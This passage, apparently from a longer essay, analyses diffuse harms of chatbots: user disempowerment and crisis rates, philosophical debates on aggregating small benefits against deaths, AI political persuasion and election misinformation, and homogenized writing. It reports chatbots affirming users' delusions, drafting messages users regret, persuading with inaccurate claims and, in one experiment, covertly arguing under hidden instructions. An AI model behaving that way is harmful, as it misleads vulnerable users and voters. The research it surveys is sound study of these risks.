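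A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on all three scales. To protect privacy, the researchers studied model-written summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than the conversations themselves.

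Anthropic published a summary of the results with these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind (9.5% in Anthropic's chart), as did roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. A developer that looks only at its overall rate will therefore greatly underestimate the risk to people who talk to the chatbot about their relationships.

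In the severe cases of reality distortion, the chatbot mostly agreed with what users already believed and rarely made things up. Some users thought relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them. They offered a technical glitch or a coincidence as evidence, the chatbot answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and they came back with a larger theory. In the action cases, users asked what to say to a partner or a date, sent the chatbot's wording unchanged, and came back for the next message.

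Anthropic emphasizes that these users asked for such replies and usually accepted them with little resistance. That matters in deciding who is responsible, since an adult may choose to take a chatbot's advice on whom to date. But it matters much less when the user is losing touch with reality, because that user is also losing the ability to judge the advice.

Sharma and colleagues also rated four conditions they expected to make disempowerment more likely. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe emotional attachment to the chatbot appeared in about one in 1,200, severe dependence on it in one in 2,500, and extreme deference to its authority in one in 3,900. The more severe these conditions were, the more often the conversation also had the potential to disempower the user, so some users face more risk than others.

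The trend over time comes from a different sample, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. This sample contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Users raised risky subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, though it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as the models made fewer plain errors, users may have complained about errors less, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

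Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's moral judgements or sent messages it had written, often because they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversation highly. This is a more dangerous form of the problem behind the flattering GPT-4o update, because the users whom the chatbot has misled most seriously may be among those who rate it highly.

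Sharma and colleagues tested whether users' apparent preference for disempowering answers affects training. They used a preference model, which scores replies during training, to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to bring out such answers. Picking by score made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. So the model's scores didn't reflect the users' apparent preference, but training with it wouldn't remove these answers either.

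### Why a transcript is weak evidence of harm

In 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. In 0.018%, or about one in 5,600, they found signs that a user had sent a message or taken a step they didn't really stand behind. These users wrote things like "it wasn't me" after sending what the chatbot had drafted. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice often don't return to tell the chatbot.

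The rates could also be too high. A person who tells Claude that the puzzle pieces are fitting together may have held the belief for years and found agreement elsewhere. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many people would have ended up the same way without the chatbot. It also looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't track whether anyone later recovered or got worse.

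The ratings are uncertain too. In a check on 50 conversations, Opus gave the same rating as a human in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. That is decent agreement, but the sample is too small to establish a rate as low as one in 1,300. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as severe reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the 110,000 conversations it read, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and the check could easily miss an error rate that low. Opus could also have rated some severe cases too low, and in a separate test the first screening step missed about 12% of the moderate and severe cases.

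Definitions can affect an estimate even more than errors do. The medical information service epocrates reports on an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which the same classifier was used with two definitions of mental health conversations, giving a share of 0.21% on the narrow definition and 4.90% on the broad one.

So the figures are good evidence that such conversations happen regularly, but only weak evidence of how many people they harm. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Those could involve fewer than 76,000 people, because someone experiencing a delusion may start several conversations in a day.

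### People in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted these shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The last column below applies the same shares to the 1.2 billion weekly users it had by December 2026.

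| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Strong emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap, since one person can show several of these signs. OpenAI also warns that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms. For example, if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The shares may also have changed since October 2025, so the last column is a rough guide. Other companies have disclosed less. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that there was no comparable figure for Google's Gemini as of May 2026.

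These numbers show how many people in crisis use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. Platformer cites a finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a year and one age group, so it isn't directly comparable, but it makes 0.15% in a week unsurprising for such a widely used product. The harm depends on how ChatGPT affects the people in the table. To illustrate with invented rates, if its replies led one in 100,000 of the 1.8 million to attempt suicide and persuaded two in 100,000 not to, it would cause 18 attempts a week and prevent 36. The net result would be a success, but the 18 people would still have a complaint if the developer could have avoided their attempts while still preventing the 36.

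Developers seem able to prevent some of this harm. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut the rate of replies falling short of its own standards by 65% to 80% in such conversations. In August 2026 the research organization Transluce published a test of 77 model variants on more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. Many of the simulated users were designed to be difficult, so these are not the rates in ordinary use. But the gap between the best and worst of the newest models suggests that some companies could still prevent a good deal of harm.

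Far fewer people are known to have been harmed than are at risk. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts of mental health harm linked to chatbots, about half from the users themselves and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. Four mentioned a death by suicide, 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts and five described harm to other people. Because people chose whether to report, the survey can't show how common such harm is. Only 32.4% of the accounts reported earlier mental illness, and 5.9% reported earlier psychosis. Unless many of the other accounts left out a history of mental illness, a developer that protected only people with a known history would miss most of these cases.

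### Can many small benefits outweigh a death?

Suppose a developer has done what it can to prevent harm, and some feature of its chatbot still leads to a few deaths a year while making life slightly easier for everyone else. Philosophers disagree about whether enough small benefits can ever justify those deaths.

Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that some number of mild headaches would be worse than one person's death. He reaches this conclusion, which most people recoil from, through a series of comparisons that are each hard to resist. A great many people losing both legs is worse than one person dying, and a far larger number suffering something slightly less bad is worse still. Repeating this step eventually leads to an enormous number of mild headaches, which are worse than the death if "worse than" is transitive. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject transitivity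 or find a step at which no number of slightly milder harms could be worse.

Norcross adds that people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives, and its main drawback would be longer journeys, yet few people think it is wrong to go without one. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks convenience can never outweigh a life. But drivers know that roads are dangerous, and most of them gain from the higher limit, while a person whose chatbot slowly draws them into a delusion has usually had no comparable warning.

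T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of addition in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million. On his theory, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and people can object only on behalf of single individuals. No viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's, and the viewers can't combine theirs.

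In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve argues that claims should be added together only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. A claim is relevant if a person could permissibly put their own smaller interest ahead of a stranger's larger one. It seems permissible to save your own hand instead of a stranger's life, so saving enough hands can outweigh saving a life. Preventing headaches can't outweigh saving a life, however many there are, because it isn't permissible to let a stranger die to spare yourself a headache.

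This view fits many people's intuitions better than the other two, but it conflicts with Norcross's series. On this view, enough lost hands outweigh a death, enough milder injuries outweigh those lost hands, and so on down to headaches, yet no number of headaches outweighs the death. Voorhoeve accepts that how much a claim counts can depend on what else is at stake in the choice. This is a drawback, because a developer could then reach different decisions about the same features depending on which ones it considered together.

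In *Justifiability to Each Person* (2003), Parfit argued that Scanlon had misdiagnosed cases like Jones's, and that utilitarians are right to add up benefits but wrong to ignore how they are distributed. Jones is in agony and the viewers are comfortable, so relieving Jones matters more per unit of pain. Scanlon's restriction can even work against the worse off. Suppose doctors can give 40 more years to one person who would otherwise die at 40, or five more years to each of a thousand people who would otherwise die at 35. Scanlon's restriction favours the one person if the claim to 40 years is stronger than any single claim to five. But helping the thousand would add far more years of life in total, and those years would go to people who would otherwise die younger.

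Parfit's alternative gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off but still takes into account how many people benefit. It explains why Jones should come before a large television audience, but not why he should come first however large the audience is, unless the extra weight is unlimited. Many people share Scanlon's conviction that the size of the audience is irrelevant, and to them Parfit's view will seem to miss the point.

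### A feature that saves a minute a week

An invented example shows how much these views differ. Suppose a chatbot has a memory feature that saves each of 100 million users a minute of retyping a week. The same feature lets a conversation about a user's delusion continue each morning from where it stopped the night before. As a result, ten people die each year who would otherwise have lived another 40 years. The developer can keep the feature or remove it.

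The feature saves users 5.2 billion minutes a year, or about 9,900 years, and the deaths take away 400 years of life. Under full aggregation, the developer should keep the feature if a saved minute is worth more than about 4% of a minute of life. If it is worth 20%, the benefit equals 1,980 years of life, nearly five times the loss.

Parfit's extra weight for the worse off could reverse this conclusion. If a year lost by one of the ten counts ten times as much, the loss would be equivalent to 4,000 years and the developer should remove the feature. If 300 million people used the feature and it caused no more deaths, the benefit would be about 5,900 years and the developer should keep it.

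On Voorhoeve's view, the number of users makes no difference. Nobody may let a stranger die to save themselves a minute a week, so the users' claims to that minute don't count and the feature must be removed. But suppose that by remembering users' medical details, the feature also saves 500 people a year from losing a foot to diabetes. Their claims are relevant to a death, and together they might be enough to justify keeping the feature. If we instead compare people strictly one against one, the feature must still be removed, because losing a foot is not as bad as dying. Scanlon was open to counting harms that are less serious than a death but serious enough to be relevant to it.

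All of this assumes that the ten who die have the strongest complaint. Johann Frick argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that we should consider the chances each person faces beforehand. With ten deaths among 100 million users, each user has a one-in-ten-million chance of dying from the feature in a given year. That risk shortens a user's expected life by about two minutes, while the feature saves 52 minutes. On this view, every user has reason to want the feature, and someone who accepts Scanlon's ban on adding up benefits can still approve of keeping it.

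But this works only if the risk is spread evenly, and Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't. If all ten deaths occur among 100,000 especially vulnerable users, each of them has a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, an expected loss of about 35 hours of life. They have a strong objection to a feature that saves them less than an hour. That objection seems to hold even if they don't know they are vulnerable, provided the developer could have found out. If the developer never checked, saying that everyone faced the same tiny risk would be a poor excuse.

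The developer could also switch the feature off only for users who show warning signs. Suppose its detection is crude, and preventing nine of the ten deaths means switching off memory for a million people. Those million people lose about 99 years of saved time in total, and nine people gain 360 years of life between them. Norcross, Parfit and Voorhoeve could all agree that this is better than leaving the feature on for everyone. Someone who looks only at the strongest individual complaint would still remove it altogether, because the one person a year who would still die has a stronger complaint than anyone who would have to type a little more.

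## Chatbots and voters who are all nudged the same way

A chatbot that makes a voter slightly keener on one candidate may do that voter no harm. Any harm comes from the election result and falls on everyone the winner governs, including people who have never used a chatbot. Elections are threshold cases, because a few hundred switched votes can decide a close race, while a hundred thousand don't change the result of a landslide. It therefore matters how strong a chatbot's nudges are, how many voters receive them and whether they all push the same way.

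### How far one conversation can move someone

The largest persuasion experiments appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. The *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the person of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Afterwards they agreed about 9.4 points more than a control group did, or 15.2 points more if they had started out opposed. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

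These are average movements along a scale. They don't mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructions to rely on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point. Training also made the models more persuasive. In one method, a model drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This made a small open model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

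More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but instructing a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence cut its share from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods may be only a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

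In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. After three to five exchanges, people's preferences had shifted more than political advertising usually shifts them, and roughly a third of the shift lasted more than a month. The researchers also found more inaccuracies in the arguments for right-wing candidates than in those for their opponents.

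Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They first compared AI with human persuaders, including championship debaters who had researched the issues for hours and could win cash prizes. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Five to ten months later, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A conversation in January would therefore have little effect on a vote in November, though one in the last week of a campaign could have much more.

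### What survives in ordinary use

The people in these experiments had agreed to discuss an issue with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them. Most people don't use chatbots this way. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of normal use, some participants spent the remaining eight weeks with a version that had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others kept the normal version for those eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

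The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

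The effect was small partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even though Velez and colleagues added economic news to the home page to create more openings. The mentions were also too brief to persuade many people. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but their views changed no more. Some users noticed, and rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did.

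This is good evidence that a company couldn't persuade many people just by quietly editing its chatbot's instructions. Basic income was meant to be an easy subject, and opinions about presidential candidates are probably harder to shift. A company could still train a model to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, or allow it to argue more openly. The experiment pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, since the chatbot always argued against the user's view. A company trying to win an election would push everyone the same way and waste some of its effort on people who already agreed.

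Voters can also start such conversations themselves. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections. Twenty-one percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Ten percent, which would be more than 25 million adults nationally, had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for.

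Such conversations are still a tiny share of the total. Velez and colleagues cite a count by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. That count covers conversations, while the poll's 10% is a share of people and includes those who asked for advice only once in the whole campaign or only planned to ask.

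### Wrong answers before the midterms

A chatbot can also affect an election by giving voters false information, even if it doesn't argue for anyone. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, of seven AI chatbots and search tools across 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about voting one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Across all the questions, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors.

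Other tests also found errors. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, report that ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Gardner's figure for clear factual errors across all questions is 5.1%. The two studies used different questions and took place months apart, so the difference isn't evidence of progress.

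A wrong deadline can favour one party if the people who get it mostly vote for the other. In the test that Gardner describes, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If Spanish speakers in a district lean towards one party, that party could lose votes because of these replies, even if they don't mention the party.

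### Parfit's sum for one vote

Millions of voters may ask a chatbot for advice, but each reply is very unlikely to decide who wins. Parfit used elections to show why that doesn't make a single act unimportant. He cites estimates that a voter in a large, closely contested state has about one chance in a hundred million of deciding an American presidential election. If one candidate would be better for Americans on average, then

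expected benefit of voting = (average benefit × number of Americans) / 100 million − cost of voting

Parfit put the number of Americans at 200 million, so the first term is twice the average benefit. For someone who counts everyone's interests equally, voting is then worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the cost of voting. If voting takes an hour that the person values at $20, the average benefit must be more than $10. As with Kagan's triggers, a very small chance of a very large effect can be a good reason to act.

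The same calculation applies to a chatbot's reply. A person who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so a switch is about twice as likely to change the result as one extra vote. If a reply has a 0.5% chance of switching a vote to the worse candidate, it has a one in ten billion chance of changing who becomes president. If the worse president would cost each of 200 million people $1,000, the reply's expected harm is $20.

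But if the reply is just as likely to switch a vote to the better candidate as to the worse one, its expected harm is zero, however strong the nudge is.

### One adviser or ten million

If 10 million voters each ask for advice and each has a 0.5% chance of switching as a result, about 50,000 will switch. If they all consult one model that always favours the same candidate, that candidate gains about 50,000 net votes.

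Now suppose that each voter asks a different adviser, who is equally likely to favour either candidate. Most of the switches cancel. Count a switch to one candidate as +1 and a switch to the other as −1. The expected total is zero, but the actual total will usually be a little above or below it, just as 50,000 coin tosses seldom give exactly 25,000 heads. The standard deviation measures the typical size of this gap. When switches are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. Each switch has a variance of 1, so 50,000 switches have a variance of 50,000, and the standard deviation is

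√50,000 ≈ 224

In about two elections out of three, the net gain for either side would be smaller than 224 votes.

More generally, if each of N voters has a chance p of switching, the net change is N × p votes when all the switches go the same way, and typically √(N × p) when their directions are random.

| Voters advised | Net votes, same direction | Typical net votes, random directions |
|---|---|---|
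| 1,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 22 |
| 10 million | 50,000 | 224 |

Sharing an adviser makes little difference among a thousand voters, but among 10 million it makes the effect more than 200 times as large. Even with a slight shared lean, where 51% of the 50,000 switches go one way and 49% the other, the net gain is 1,000 votes, over four times the typical result of random switching.

The gap between the candidates changes by twice the net votes, so by 100,000 in the first case and about 450 in the second. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Florida cast a little under 6% of the national vote, so if the 10 million were spread evenly among voters, about 2,800 of the switches would be in Florida. If they all went to one candidate, the gap would change by about 5,700 votes, ten times Bush's lead. If they went in random directions, the gap would typically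 change by about 100 votes, too few to reverse the result. Few elections are that close, though. Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes in 2020, and on the same assumptions he would have kept the state even if every switch had gone against him.

By Parfit's figure, each extra vote has one chance in a hundred million of deciding the presidency. Changing the gap by 100,000 votes would then have only roughly one chance in a thousand of deciding it, even if all the switches happened in large, closely contested states. That chance is small, but a developer shouldn't ignore it, because the result would affect a whole country.

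The 0.5% is also an assumption, half of Velez and colleagues' uncertain estimate for a deliberate eight-week campaign on an easier subject. A model with an unintended lean would probably switch fewer votes, unless people asked it for advice on how to vote.

### Whether rival models cancel out

Voters use different chatbots, so one company's lean could offset another's. But the leans of a few chatbots offset each other far less than those of millions of separate advisers. If seven equally popular chatbots each picked a candidate by coin toss and nudged all their users toward that candidate, the typical net gain would be 50,000 / √7, or about 19,000 votes.

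Chatbots' political leans probably aren't independent of one another. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) summarizes earlier research in which language models consistently gave left-leaning answers to political questionnaires. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that several families of models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. This is weaker evidence that chatbots move voters to the left, because a model that readily agrees with left-wing users may not change anyone else's mind. According to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, Forum AI found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT tended to present facts with a leftward slant and that only Grok tended to lean the other way. Grok could offset the other three only if it influenced about as many voters as they do together.

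Models can also share a bias unrelated to ideology. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably benefit the more vocal candidates. If all chatbots draw on the same web pages, a candidate whose material fills those pages gains an advantage from every chatbot.

The nudges are less uniform because users ask different things. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes an MIT project whose researchers thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias. A chatbot that flatters its users would push left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right. Those pushes would largely cancel out in the vote count, though they might leave the two sides further apart.

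Users may resist a chatbot's political lean once they know about it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans, some of whom read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive. This effect doesn't protect people against a lean they haven't heard about.

### When the arguments are good

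Some of this influence may not be harmful at all. Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic government depends on persuasion, and that ideally voters change their minds when they meet a better argument. If a candidate's tax plan would fail, and a chatbot accurately explains why to 10 million people, the 50,000 net votes that follow are a benefit. Advice that moved those voters in random directions would be worse.

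Some evidence supports this hopeful view. The UK AI Security Institute found that about one in eight British voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 election. It also found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. A fair judgement of chatbots has to compare them with what voters would otherwise have read, and much campaign material is misleading too.

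Correlation makes good advice add up as efficiently as bad advice, so it isn't a harm in itself. But voters can't easily tell which they are getting. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly people suspected it of lying.

David Rand, a senior author of both papers from December 2025, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". For example, a chatbot could give one candidate's supporters three true criticisms of their candidate, and the other's supporters only one. Neither conversation would contain a false sentence or an unreasonable argument, but someone who asked the chatbot the same questions about both candidates would see the difference.

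The company that trains the model can ask it those paired questions before every release. If the company finds a lean and keeps it to help a candidate, it acts wrongly even if the candidate loses by a million votes. If it never checks, it can be accused of negligence, as with the flattering GPT-4o update. It has a better defence if the model favours a candidate only because the evidence does, but it would have to show this for each issue, and the other candidate's supporters will often dispute what the evidence is.

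## Writing that grows more alike though each writer gains

When people use a chatbot to help them write, the resulting sameness may be a problem even if every suggestion is good. By contrast, advice that pushes every voter in the same direction does harm only if that direction is wrong. This makes writing the clearest example of emergent harm, which comes from many acts together rather than from any single act.

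In an early and influential study of this problem, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote unaided. The rest could request three-sentence plot ideas from GPT-4, with a limit of one idea for some writers and five for others, and nearly nine in ten requested at least one. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

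Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness (roughly, how suitable and publishable a story was). Writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test gained most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding, a long list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. They then scored each story from 0 to 100 on how close it was to the average of the others in its group. Unaided stories averaged about 90. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. These are modest increases, around a tenth of the gap between the most and least typical unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser still saw a potential social dilemma, because each writer has a reason to use the tool, but the stories as a whole become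 less novel if they all do.

### How much models repeat themselves and one another

If rival chatbots offered different ideas, people could restore some of the variety by using different products. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* by sending 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, 50 times each. On a scale where 1 means identical, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

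The models do repeat ideas, but less than these raw scores suggest. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. They found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them score above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

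A more serious gap is that Jiang and colleagues didn't give the same requests to people. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in about 90% of the metaphors for time they checked from the original data, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers for comparison but set them aside because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

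Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, compared lists of unusual uses for a brick from 240 people and 66 models, and the human lists covered a much wider range of ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that AI conditions produced a narrower range of product ideas in all 32 comparisons. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled earlier experiments and found that variety fell by 0.86 standard deviations when people worked with AI. That is a large effect, but it comes from only six observations.

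The loss of variety seems to depend on whether the writer or the AI supplies the idea. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some wrote alone, some received ideas from AI, and some thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. Metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas. Writers who used AI only for the explanation produced metaphors about as varied as those of people working alone, although their AI-polished explanations grew more alike. Non-native speakers working alone produced a wider range of metaphors than native speakers did, but this advantage was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas.

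This may explain why some studies find little loss. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that AI made the style more uniform but left the core content the same. Whether that counts as homogenization depends on whether the concern is style or content.

### Petitions, application essays and research papers

In autumn 2023 the petition website Change.org fully launched a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. American, British and Canadian users got it eleven weeks before Australians did. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this gap to separate the tool's effect from other changes over time. Average similarity between petitions rose by 23%. Independent raters also found petitions from the period when the tool was available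 better written and more persuasive.

Yet the petitions did no better. The share that attracted a comment within a month fell by about 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have lacked substance, that readers may have suspected AI, or that people may have done less to promote a petition they hadn't really written. None of these explanations depends on petitions becoming more alike, so the study doesn't show that similarity reduced signatures, but it does cast doubt on the assumption that each writer gains.

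University applications raise the same doubt. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme that forbids AI writing. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classed as mainly AI-written. Essays had improved since ChatGPT appeared, especially in grammar and style. But in the two years before 2025, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points compared with similar applicants. Admissions officers could often recognize these essays, and gave lower marks to those they suspected were AI-written. The study didn't measure how similar the essays were, though a recognizable AI style is presumably one that many essays share.

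*Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) found that research abstracts by authors who adopted GPT moved towards its style, while the style of other authors' abstracts stayed the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of an author's native language had weakened in recent abstracts. Rewriting every abstract with one model weakened them further, which gives an upper limit on how much they might weaken if everybody used the same tool for everything.

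The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), examines what scientists work on. It covers 41.3 million papers and many kinds of AI tools, including some much older than chatbots. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but their work clustered in areas with plenty of data. Some of that advantage probably reflects which scientists choose to use AI. The narrowing also has a different cause from the one in the story experiment, since scientists may choose data-rich topics without a chatbot suggesting them.

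### A hundred writers

A small model shows how a tool can help each user and still leave all of them worse off. Suppose there are 100 writers. Using an assistant improves a writer's own result by 2, but it also makes everyone's work a little less distinctive, which lowers every writer's result by 0.05, including the user's own. If k writers use it, then

result for a user = 2 − 0.05k

result for a non-user = −0.05k

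Whatever the others do, a writer ends up 1.95 better off by using the assistant than by abstaining. But if all 100 use it, each ends up at 2 − 5 = −3.

In this example, every use does more harm than good, including the first. It gives the user 2 and takes 0.05 from each of 100 people, a total of 5, so its overall effect is −3. Each use can therefore be faulted on its own, without considering the whole set. The writers miss this if they look only at their own results, or if they make the mistake, described by Parfit, of ignoring losses of 0.05 because they are so small.

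Whether using the assistant does overall harm depends on the size of the group. Suppose a writer who uses it gains g, and each of the N writers in the group loses c as a result. Using it benefits that writer when g is greater than c, but does overall harm when g is less than N × c. With these numbers, it does no overall harm in a group of 30 writers but does in any group of more than 40.

Now suppose that similarity does no harm until most writers use the assistant, perhaps because readers still find enough variety. Once there are 51 users, readers lose interest and every writer's result falls by 5. Additional users don't increase this loss.

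| Writers using the assistant | Total effect, steady loss | Total effect, loss only above 50 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +2 |
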